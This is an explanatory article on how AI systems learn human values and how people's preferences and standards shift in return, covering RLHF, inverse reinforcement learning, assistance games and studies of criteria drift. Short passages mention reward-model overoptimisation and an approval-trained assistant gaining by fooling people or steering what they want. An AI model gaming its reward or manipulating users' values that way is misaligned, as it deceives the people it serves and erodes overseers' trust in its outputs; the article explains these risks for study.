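# Co-construction of values by people and AI systems

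## How AI systems learn what people want, and how people change in return

Co-construction of values is the idea, or the practice, of a person and an AI system working out what the person values as they interact, without a full specification beforehand. It is part of value alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Most methods in that field treat people as a source of information, and the system learns from their judgments. But people also change in response to the system. They find better ways of getting a point across to it, revise their idea of a good answer after reading a few dozen, and sometimes come to care about different things.

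Here, the learner is the AI system that infers what people want or trains on their judgments. The evaluator is the person who supplies those judgments, or another model standing in for that person. Mutual adaptation occurs when the learner and the evaluator each change in response to the other.

Suppose a woman is offered a better-paid job in another city, but her partner wants to stay. Over several weeks she talks the decision through with an AI assistant, which adjusts to her reactions.

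### Demonstrations, comparisons and written principles

AI systems usually learn what people want from demonstrations, comparisons, or written instructions and principles. In a demonstration, a person performs a task and the system treats the actions as evidence of the goal. In a comparison, a person picks the better of two outputs. Instructions and principles state the aim in words. The assistant could look at how the woman dealt with earlier job offers, show her two draft answers and record her choice, or follow a typed request, such as not to push her towards the money.

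*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 articles, reports that people have trouble stating their preferences explicitly and struggle to express values apart from concrete examples. Comparing answers is easier for them. It is also far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives as a core reason why comparison data works so well.

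Whatever the source, the learner needs some way to represent what it has learned. The usual one is a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is. In the standard form, the worth of a whole course of events ξ is the sum of the rewards along the way:

U(ξ) = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

Here s is the situation at each step and a is the action taken. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that such a sum cannot easily express concerns that stretch over time, such as keeping a promise, unless the description of each situation includes the relevant history. If the woman promised her partner two years ago that they would settle down, a reward function defined over salary, rent and distance leaves out that promise.

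Inverse reinforcement learning infers from demonstrations a reward function that would explain them. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem for behaviour assumed to be optimal and identified its main difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. Suppose the woman has already turned down two distant jobs. Loyalty to her partner would explain that, but so would a dislike of moving house, or a reward function that gives every option zero and so makes every choice equally good. Ng and Russell proposed picking the reward function that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives, though this does not guarantee that the chosen function is the right one.

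Later methods allow for human mistakes. They commonly assume Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of c). When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human errors are not random in this way. Framing effects and loss aversion bias choices in particular directions, and a learner that assumes random errors will treat these biases as preferences.

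Comparisons lead to a reward model, a learned approximation of people's judgments that developers use to train another system. The model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict which answer people picked. In the standard version, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the score. Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance either way. A lead of one point means about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points about 88 per cent.

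Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses a reward model to train a language model. Lambert describes three steps, which OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard in 2022. Developers first train a language model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it responds to requests instead of just continuing text. They then collect people's comparisons of answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to favour answers that score well. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly. In either case, the comparisons are only a proxy for what people want, and optimising too hard against a reward model produces answers that score well without being better.

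Written principles can replace part of the human evaluator's work. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a language model criticises and revises answers using a list of principles. A model then judges which of two answers better fits a given principle, and these judgments replace human comparisons. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but not very biased, while model judgments are consistent but more biased. Replacing the human evaluator also makes the adaptation one-sided, because nobody reads the answers and has a chance to reconsider their own views.

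### Preferences and values

A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as one answer over another. A value is a more general concern, such as security or loyalty, that guides many preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because we can know how a person ranks two options without knowing why, or even whether the person likes one more, tends to choose it, or judges it better all things considered.

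A single choice can therefore mislead a learner. Say the woman picks an answer that opens with the salary over one that opens with her partner. She may be ambitious, or she may have found the other answer long-winded or noticed that it got the name of the city wrong. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes this as the most basic limitation of modelling values through preferences, since a preference mixes values with other signals.

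Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a three-stage model of how values turn into preferences. A person evaluates the options by several separate concerns, weighs those concerns against each other where possible, and then decides. For example, a job might do well on achievement and financial security but badly on loyalty. The person can rank it against another option only if she can trade these concerns off. The model allows for cases where she cannot, so that neither option is better and they are not equal either. A reward function cannot represent such cases because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are always either equal or ranked.

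Her value priorities are the relative weights she gives to each concern at a particular moment. Much of the alignment literature takes its list of concerns from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) summarises his theory as treating values as a system in which some support each other and others conflict. For example, achievement and power conflict with benevolence. Preferences can change while priorities stay the same. If she learns that rents in the new city would use up the whole pay rise, she may no longer want the job, even though she cares about money as much as before.

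Researchers often ignore the distinction between values and preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026). They found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them. They also classed 53 per cent of the papers as treating values as static, but this figure is less reliable because the readers agreed on that question only 51 per cent of the time, little better than chance by the paper's own statistics. The word "value" adds to the confusion because in reinforcement learning, as Lambert notes, it means a numerical estimate of future reward and has nothing to do with ethics.

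### Three changes in the evaluator

Suppose the woman picks the answer that opens with the salary in the first week. In the fourth week, she is offered a similar pair and picks the answer that opens with her partner, though no new facts have come to light. The learner now has two conflicting judgments from one person, and at least three different changes could explain the conflict.

She may have changed only how she teaches, not what she wants or what she thinks a good answer is. By the fourth week she has noticed that the assistant keeps coming back to money, so she rewards any answer that does not, including some she finds a little sentimental. She might go further and reject a distant vacancy she would actually have looked at, to teach the assistant how much distance matters. That is a teaching demonstration, an action chosen to inform the learner even if it is not the best action for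 the task.

An experiment with a driving game shows that people's expressed preferences can change in this way. In the game, a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. People compared short stretches of driving. They could favour the stretch that scored more points or the one with fewer departures from the best possible play, and these two rules sometimes give opposite rankings. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to steer people towards a particular rule by displaying the relevant quantities, training people in the rule, or rewording the question. Displaying the quantities and training people both brought choices close to the intended rule, whichever it was. Rewording worked only for some rules in some settings. When trained people had to apply a rule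 to a new game, they stopped conforming to one of the rules, possibly because of fatigue.

The points in the game never changed, so people's choices shifted because they turned the points into rankings differently. No one can hold the points fixed in a decision about a job and a partner, but the result is still evidence against treating every shift in expressed preferences as a shift in values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite earlier findings that annotators adjust their answers when they believe they are shaping a learning system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm.

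The woman may instead have changed her standards for good advice while still giving her ambition and her loyalty the same weight. At the start she thought a good answer was a complete list of advantages and drawbacks. After reading twenty such lists, she finds them useless and looks for answers that address what each of the two would be giving up.

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) found that nine experienced developers' criteria changed as they graded a language model's outputs, which the paper calls criteria drift. The developers had to start grading to find out what criteria to grade by. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Five developers added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two developers began by requiring every item the model extracted from a text to be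 a proper noun, but after seeing how often the outputs failed, they wanted to require this of only most items.

The developers may have lowered their standards to suit what the model could do, rather than learned anything about quality. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that criteria shifted as people reviewed outputs, and it raises the possibility that participants were responding to features of those particular outputs. Language models that write evaluation criteria show a similar tendency. Shankar and colleagues studied only nine specialists, who had little time to repeat the process. Their study also shows how easily the kinds of change mix. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade without thinking it bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Any system trained on those grades would have learned this teaching choice as a standard.

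Finally, the woman may have changed what she values. After a month of conversations about her relationship, she may care less about advancement and more about a shared life, and would now turn down jobs she would once have accepted. McKinlay and colleagues describe a social media user who at first wants entertainment but later puts mental health first, so a recommender system aligned with the earlier priority no longer serves that person. Tzeng and Dignum add that behaviour shapes values as well as following from them, so the weeks of conversation could have been a cause of the change. Both papers rely on concepts and examples, and neither measures a change in anyone's values.

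The choice in the fourth week looks the same in all three cases. This is Ng and Russell's degeneracy again, now with an evaluator who can change. Other observations could help distinguish the cases. If she was only teaching, she should return to her earlier choices once she believes that nobody is training anything on them. If her standard for advice has changed, she should judge the answers from the first week differently when she re-reads them, even though she leans the same way about the job. If her values have changed, the change should also affect what she tells her partner and what she does about the offer. In practice, the changes can reinforce each other. Once she has started looking for answers that mention her partner, she will read more about her partner, and that may alter how much the relationship matters to her.

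### Four views of mutual adaptation

One view is that people already have goals and must convey them to the system. Mutual adaptation is then good when it helps the person teach more clearly and the system learn better, as in formal models of cooperation between the two. A second view is that people form some of their values while working with the system, so there is no complete set of values for it to discover. A third is that a system able to change what people value needs limits on its influence, where influence means the difference between how a person's values develop with the system and how they would have developed without it. Formal models of changing preferences are attempts to state those limits. The fourth is that people and AI systems should both keep changing, because a system built around people's past values may keep them from revising those values, a state known as lock-in.

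The four views differ on how to judge a change like the woman's. If she ends the month caring more about her partner than about her career, the exchange may have helped her reach values she would stand by, or it may have distorted her values by influencing her in a way she would have good reason to reject. The views also differ on what would count as a good reason.

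## The view that people have goals already and must convey them

On this view, the woman with the job offer knew from the first week how much money mattered to her compared with her partner, and she spent the next four weeks conveying that to the assistant. She corrected it when it kept returning to the salary, it changed its answers, and she changed her corrections in turn, but her goal stayed the same. Mutual adaptation is a kind of communication, and it has worked if the assistant ends up serving the goal she started with.

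There is a good case for this view. It explains why someone's choices can shift when nothing she cares about has changed, as happened in the driving game, where the points stayed the same throughout. It also provides a definite standard for judging an exchange, which is whether it served the goal the person started with. Finally, it removes a motive for manipulation. An assistant trained on people's approval can gain by fooling them, but one rewarded for how well things turn out by a person's existing goal gains nothing by misleading her about the outcome or talking her into wanting something easier.

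### One reward function and two players

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard formal version of this view. It describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the situation s, each player's action, and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start and the robot has to learn it, though both know the prior probability of each value of θ. At every step both players see the situation, act and receive the reward, after which the situation changes but θ stays the same. The players try to maximise the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

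Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning differs from this cooperative game in two ways. First, taken literally, it would have the robot adopt the human's reward function as its own, so a robot that watched someone make coffee would try to get coffee for itself. In the game, the robot always aims to get the human what she wants. Second, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes the human acts as if no robot were present. In the game, she has a reason to explain, demonstrate and correct, because a better-informed robot earns more reward for both of them, so teaching and learning need no separate reward.

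Most later work calls these games assistance games. The name also covers an earlier model by Fern and colleagues, in which an assistant helps a person reach a goal that is hidden from it. That model treated the person as part of the environment, so it could not represent her incentive to teach the assistant.

### Why one agent's problem is enough

Cooperative games with private information are usually very hard to solve. Each player has seen things the other has not and must account for what the other may have seen, and this history grows with every step. The cooperative game here is easier because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other does not.

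Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the two-player problem into a problem for one imaginary coordinator, who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule of the form "if θ is this, do that". The human looks up her own θ and acts on the rule. From her action, the coordinator works out which values of θ have become more likely. The coordinator therefore faces a well-studied type of problem called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), here with a single agent making decisions while uncertain about one fixed quantity.

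The number of hidden states in this problem is the number of situations times the number of possible goals. With 100 situations and 10 goals, there are 1,000 hidden states, however long the game lasts. The players can play optimally using only the current situation and the robot's belief, meaning the probability it gives to each possible goal.

The coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, but nobody can program a person this way, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. The calculation gives the best result a human and a robot could achieve with perfect coordination beforehand. It does not show how two independent parties would reach that result.

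### The office-supplies example

Their main example shows why a human who acts as if the robot were absent teaches it poorly. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

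Suppose θ is 0.49, so a paperclip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51. If the human thinks only about her own turn, she makes two staples. If the robot assumes she is thinking this way, it concludes from the two staples that θ is below 0.5. The average of the possible values is 0.25, at which a staple is worth 0.75, so 90 staples look much better to the robot than 50 of each. A human who thinks only about her own turn would make one of each only if the two were worth exactly the same, so if the robot sees one of each, it makes 50 of each.

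| The human makes | Worth now | The robot then makes | Worth later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

Making one of each gives her 0.02 less on her own turn but 4.10 more on the robot's, so it is a teaching demonstration as defined earlier.

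The same calculation gives the full range of θ over which she should teach. If she makes one of each, the total value is 1 + 50 = 51, and if she and the robot make only staples, it is 92 × (1 − θ). Making one of each is therefore better once θ passes 41/92, or about 0.446, and by symmetry it stays better up to 51/92, or about 0.554. That range covers roughly 11 per cent of the possible goals. A robot that knew θ would make 50 of each between 4/9 and 5/9, which is almost the same range. In the narrow gaps between the two ranges, the robot would do slightly better with the right information, but the human would lose more by conveying it than she would gain from the robot's better choice.

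The arrangement is stable even if the robot learns that the human is teaching, because 50 of each is still its best reply to a mixed choice and 90 of one item is still its best reply to two of the same. If the robot expects the human to ignore it, her best reply is to take it into account, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to do so. A system that assumes otherwise will misinterpret its most skilful users.

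They also tested the idea on a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. A demonstrator who simply maximised reward went straight to the best spot on the map and stayed there, which taught the robot little about anywhere else. A demonstrator who chose an informative route also visited other good areas. The informative routes led to better results on all three measures. Both demonstrators were algorithms, so the test shows that such teaching helps the robot learn, but not whether people teach this way. Later experiments on human teachers address that question.

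### When the robot expects to be taught

In the office-supplies example the robot still interprets the human as if she were working alone. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) presents a model in which both sides take the teaching into account. The human is "pedagogic", meaning she chooses her actions partly for what the robot will infer from them, and the robot is "pragmatic", meaning it interprets her actions with this in mind. The model draws on research into how people teach one another and how listeners work out what a speaker means.

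The human chooses according to a version of the Boltzmann rule from the previous section:

P(a_H) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

Here b is the robot's belief about θ, and Q is the best result the pair can expect if she takes action a_H. As before, a higher β means that she chooses the best option more reliably. Unlike ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, this model includes b, so an action can score well by advancing the task or by leaving the robot better placed to help. The robot then uses these probabilities to update its belief by Bayes' rule.

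This is circular, because Q depends on how the robot will interpret an action, and the robot's interpretation depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues solve this by working backwards from the end of the game. At each step, they look for an equilibrium, which is a choice rule and an interpretation that are consistent with each other.

In a simulated kitchen, a human wants soup, but the robot starts out expecting salad. At one point she waits instead of adding spinach, which only the salad needs. A robot that assumes she is acting as if it already knew her goal learns too little from this and fails to work out what she wants. A pragmatic robot, seeing the same actions, reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach then to make that clear, so it switches to soup.

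With four recipes and no initial leaning towards any of them, the pragmatic robot and pedagogic human cooked the right meal 97 per cent of the time at β = 5, compared with 46 per cent under ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Most of this advantage disappeared when the human was very erratic (β = 1), with success rates of 29 and 24 per cent. These values were computed for a simulated human who followed the same model that the robot used to interpret her, and real people would fit that model less well.

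The gain comes from a pattern common in ordinary speech. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners infer that not all of them are. "Some" would be true even if all were red, but a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes this reasoning with a table that has a row for each thing the teacher might say and a column for each thing she might mean. Rescaling each row to add up to one gives the learner's interpretation, and doing the same with each column gives the teacher's choice of words. Repeating the two steps lets each side take account of the other.

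In a two-by-two version, a speaker says that "all" or "some" of the apples are red. "All" fits only the case where every apple is red, and "some" also fits the case where only some are. A literal listener who hears "some" gives a 50 per cent chance to "not all". If the listener allows for the speaker's choice of word, this rises to 75 per cent after one round, then to 83 and 88, and it approaches certainty with further rounds. Wang and colleagues class most models of value alignment, including those of Hadfield-Menell and Fisac, as stopping after one step, although Fisac and colleagues present theirs as a fixed point. In an example where the teacher states a number of apples, the learner recovers the right number every time with the full calculation, but scores only half as well with one step.

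### Conventions and how they fail

More than one equilibrium may exist. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human who can press a blue or a red button to make a robot fetch a blue or a red object. Matching the colours is an equilibrium, but so is reversing them. If the human expects the robot to fetch the red object when she presses blue, she should press blue whenever she wants red, and the robot should then keep fetching red. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The reward function does not determine which convention they use, since both get her exactly what she wants.

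People usually settle such cases by choosing whatever stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Problems arise when the two sides differ over what stands out. Wang and colleagues prove that small differences in starting assumptions do little harm as long as both sides choose with some randomness. When both always choose the option they rate best, a small difference can make communication fail completely. For example, suppose the human leans towards matching colours by 51 to 49 and the robot leans towards the reverse by the same margin. If each chooses according to these odds, the robot fetches the right object about half the time. If each always uses the convention it favours, the robot is wrong every time.

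A similar risk arises when the robot wrongly expects the person to be teaching it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example with building blocks in which the gains and losses are easy to calculate. A human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, the human first. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot initially gives the wide shape a 20 per cent chance.

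If the human wants the wide shape, she has to place her block at the side. If she wants the tall one and is not thinking about the robot, she might place it at the side or on top. A literal robot that sees a block at the side therefore raises its estimate of the chance that she wants the wide shape from 20 per cent to only a third, and puts its own block on top, which makes the tall shape. If she had placed hers on top, the robot would also have completed the tall shape, so nothing she can do gets her the wide one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling. Assuming that she is more rational does not remove this ceiling, because even a perfectly rational person working alone could place the block at the side to build either shape.

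A pragmatic robot interprets the same move differently. It reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would do better to place her block on top, which is unambiguous, so a block at the side must mean the wide shape. The apple example works the same way, with "some" corresponding to the side and "all" to the top. If the human is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain that she wants the wide shape. At β = 5, its belief in the wide shape is about 71 per cent under the paper's formulas, which is enough for it to act correctly.

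If people are not teaching, and one in five of them wants the wide shape, the literal robot fails that fifth and serves everyone else. The pragmatic robot serves the fifth but fails half of the others, those who wanted the tall shape and happened to start at the side. It therefore fails 40 per cent of people, compared with 20 per cent for the literal robot. It would fail no one if everyone taught. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge a similar existing criticism, that pragmatic robots are more sensitive to wrong assumptions about the human. They answer that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does, and so leaves every outcome within her reach. This is a real advantage if she can find out how the robot interprets her, but it does little for someone who meets the robot only once.

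### How far the games can be solved

For years, researchers solved these games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have since identified a class of games that a computer can solve exactly and quickly, in time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions open to each player. This class requires that every goal have its own signal, which the human can send without penalty. The block game qualifies, but the office-supplies game does not, because teaching carries a penalty of 0.02 and three possible signals cannot distinguish every goal in a continuous range.

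*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a much larger problem, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in the game Minecraft without seeing the plan. They build on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types (including air), which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Correctly placing or removing a block earns a point, and each mistake loses one.

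An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions before choosing one. The method extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself.

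Training also needed a simulated human. To make one, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and combined a model that imitates them with some planning ahead. Models based only on near-optimal play built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. This matters for the theory because most of the formal work relies on the assumption that people act near-optimally, with some noise.

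With the chosen simulated human, the AssistanceZero assistant built 26 per cent of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert, much as in the first stage of RLHF, built 3 per cent and saved the human about four actions. In a study, 16 participants each built the same house once alone and once with each of three helpers, in varying order. On a five-point scale, they rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that after they removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed the remaining misplaced ones.

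This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a detailed goal from ordinary actions. It is weaker evidence of mutual adaptation, because the simulated human stayed fixed during training and the assistant learned the best response to that one model. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare their method with full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to the game. Participants could display the plan as a see-through blueprint, so they did not have to work out what kind of house they wanted.

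Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating chat messages as moves in the same kind of game, with another model judging whether the user's task is done. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies a version of this to assistants that ask clarifying questions. The user's intent is described in ordinary language and hidden from the assistant, and the reward comes at the end of the exchange. The assistant's internal model of the user deliberately differs from the simulated user in the tests, which makes them fairer than the kitchen test.

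### A goal that is fixed and known

The main objection is that these games assume the woman with the job offer already has settled preferences. In the formal definition, she sees θ before the first move, and θ never changes. But she may not settle how to weigh her career against her partner until she has to choose, in which case the robot has beliefs about a θ that does not exist yet. The next section discusses evidence that people often form preferences when someone asks for them.

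The games also assume completeness, meaning that a person's goal ranks any two outcomes against each other. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) starts from an assistance game in which each person has a single numerical utility, and notes that this assumes completeness. That assumption rules out the case described earlier, in which a person cannot trade one concern off against another.

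Defenders of this view can easily account for people who express their goals badly. The Boltzmann rule allows for mistakes, and AssistanceZero's simulated human imitates real players. But behavior can only be a noisy signal of a goal if the person already has one.

This view can partly account for preferences that change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game played over many rounds in which the human's preference can differ from one round to the next. In each round, she sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive a reward that the assistant can observe. The paper gives each player an efficient learning method. Over enough rounds, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies could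 have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false.

The human's method seldom changes strategy, and the assistant's method adapts when her strategy changes. This is a sensible way for a convention to form. But the guarantee holds only if she follows the prescribed method, which ordinary users will not do. It also requires her whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. Her preferences can differ between week one and week four, but only if the assistant has no influence on the change.

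Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn when preferences can depend on earlier rounds. Those limits concern the worst case, where an adversary picks each new preference to cause trouble. The proof rules out a general guarantee, but an assistant might still serve a woman who gradually comes to care more about her partner, because her preferences aren't chosen to thwart it. Even where the guarantee holds, it is based on each round's own preference, so it doesn't establish whether her week-one or week-four priorities are better.

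Another defence is to treat a higher-level goal as the fixed one. Laidlaw and colleagues allow θ to stand for any information that defines the shared goal, so it could be whatever life the woman would endorse after thinking it over properly, rather than a ranking of jobs. This goal could stay fixed while her views about the job changed, and the weeks of conversation would count as progress towards it. But the results above depend on one player knowing the reward function and conveying it to the other, and here neither the woman nor the assistant would know it.

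## The view that people form values while working with the system

Suppose a woman spends weeks talking with an AI assistant about her career and her partner. Both matter to her, but she has never had to give up much of one for the other. If neither she nor the assistant knows what life she would endorse, there may not yet be an answer. On this view, she works out how to weigh the two during these conversations, and the assistant takes part in this whether or not its designers intended it to.

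The case for co-construction starts from the claim that when people have no finished preference, the way they are asked what they want affects their answer. In that case no method of asking is neutral, so designers who mean only to extract a person's preference will shape it by accident. They would do better to design the exchange to help the person think the matter through, as tools for reflective dialogue and for simulating the results of a choice aim to do. Psychologists were testing the starting claim long before language models existed.

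### Preferences that depend on the question

*The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) borrows a joke about three baseball umpires to describe three views of values. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." On the first view, values exist as body temperature does, and people report them with some error. On the second, people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. On the third, people construct their values when someone asks about them. Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the third view.

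Much of that evidence concerns preference reversals, in which people rank the same two options differently depending on how an experimenter asks. Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one such study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average, and participants chose each about equally often. But when they later named their lowest selling price for each bet, about 88 per cent asked more for the bet with the 79-chip prize, including 87 per cent of those who had chosen the other bet.

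Carelessness does not easily explain this, because random slips should produce the opposite reversal about as often. The figures imply that only about one in ten of those who chose the big prize asked more for the safer bet. Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down, usually by too little, but give more weight to the odds when they choose. In line with this, reversals were less common when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners (24 per cent) than when they were money (41 per cent).

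A similar gap appears in choices that don't involve gambling. When researchers asked people to choose between two road safety programmes, 67 per cent chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other participants saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in a number that would make the two equally attractive. Judging by those numbers, only 4 per cent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

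An assistant that asks someone considering a move what pay rise would make it worthwhile may draw their attention to money. If it asks which life they would choose, they may decide by the one consideration they think most important. RLHF relies on people choosing between answers, so its data may also favour whatever they consider most important in an answer more than it would if they had to state a trade-off.

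Economists tried to eliminate preference reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible objections, redesigned the experiment to deal with them, and still found reversals. Later experimenters eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Someone who believes that people already have values but report them imperfectly could say that practice taught participants to report what they had wanted all along. But participants may equally have adopted a consistent rule because inconsistency cost them money.

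The preference reversals allow a similar dispute. People may have a definite preference between the bets that asking for a price distorts, much as a thermometer can read too high. However, these experiments do not show whether the price or the choice is accurate, and Slovic points out that calling a bet overpriced does not make the choice the true preference.

He expects people to construct values mainly when a choice is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as choosing a job or career. He and two colleagues suggested that people who run surveys on the value of wetlands or clean air should work like architects, helping respondents build a position they can defend, rather than like archaeologists uncovering a position that already exists.

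Slovic also reports a warning from the philosopher Douglas MacLean about medical consent. The usual defence of shared decision-making is that the doctor informs and the patient decides. That defence fails if the doctor helps construct the patient's preference while explaining the options. The doctor then has to help knowingly and without dominating the patient. An AI assistant that talks to someone for a month is in much the same position.

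### Standards that people find by grading

Criteria drift, the tendency to revise standards while grading, suggests that people also construct the standards they use to judge a language model. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, nine developers each had up to 40 minutes to write automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. Two graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, but even people who graded first refined their criteria as they went on.

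Developers can agree on a written criterion and still interpret it differently. All nine developers wanted no hashtags in the output. One thought the model should leave out Nike if the tweet mentioned it only as #Nike, while another wanted the model to list Nike without the symbol. The first developer could refine the rule only after grading several outputs.

The criteria might have settled with more time, but *Who Validates the Validators?* suggests that criteria fitted to one set of outputs may have to change again with a new model or prompt. The paper compares this to courts, whose standards never fully settle because new cases keep arriving. This is plausible, but 40-minute sessions are too short to establish it.

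*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* tested criteria drift in nutrition and maths teaching. Experts and lay users wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, and again after seeing a model's answer. The experts often had their criteria ready at the first stage. These were mostly facts that an answer must get right, and the experts added more when they spotted errors. Lay users cared more about whether an answer was easy to use, and added criteria when they noticed something missing. This suggests that construction is a matter of degree. A dietitian has built many of her standards over years of practice, so she has less to work out when she uses the model.

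The experts, lay users and language models in the study produced more similar lists of criteria after seeing the answers. This is a concern for co-construction because a person who builds her standards from the assistant's answers may end up with standards that suit the assistant. But people do not always relax a standard when they revise it. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), users of EvalAssist, a tool for writing and testing criteria, also revised their criteria as they worked, some narrowing them and others broadening them.

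These studies are about standards for a product, so they are stronger evidence that people lack finished criteria than that people lack finished values.

### Diaries and workshops with researchers

Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) come closer to studying values in *Co-Constructing Alignment*. They held four workshops of about three hours each, with 12 participants who used language models as research assistants. These ranged from novices to expert users and came from engineering, the social sciences and the humanities. In the two weeks beforehand, the participants kept a diary of exchanges in which a model's response did not fit the situation, recording what they had asked for, where the response went wrong, what they did about it and how the exchange ended.

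Many entries described ordinary failures, such as invented references, but others described subtler ones. One participant asked broadly for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American material. Another asked for advice on handling distress among research participants, and ChatGPT suggested that a study of lived experience was incomplete unless it involved people in the middle of a mental health crisis.

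Participants rarely recognised a value at the time. At the workshop, they worked from what had happened to why it had bothered them, and from there to what was at stake, such as research integrity or care for people. Each group then agreed on a goal, after which participants chose images as metaphors for how they wanted to work with the model and sketched controls for it. From this material Arzberger and colleagues draw four roles for users:

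- A calibrator adjusts the model to a particular context, for instance with sliders that trade one value against another.
- A sensemaker looks for the assumptions behind an answer. One participant proposed a world map showing which regions an answer drew on.
- A community steward helps to set shared norms, for example through a common library of prompts.
- A boundary setter decides when to limit use of the model or not to use it at all.

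The boundary setter has no obvious place in the assistance games, which start with the assistant already present. One participant proposed daily limits on use, and another proposed a guide that would prompt people to consider whether the model was likely to help. A group concerned with research on vulnerable people treated withdrawal as a choice consistent with their values, not as a failure. For the woman with the job offer, withdrawing could mean closing the assistant and talking to her partner.

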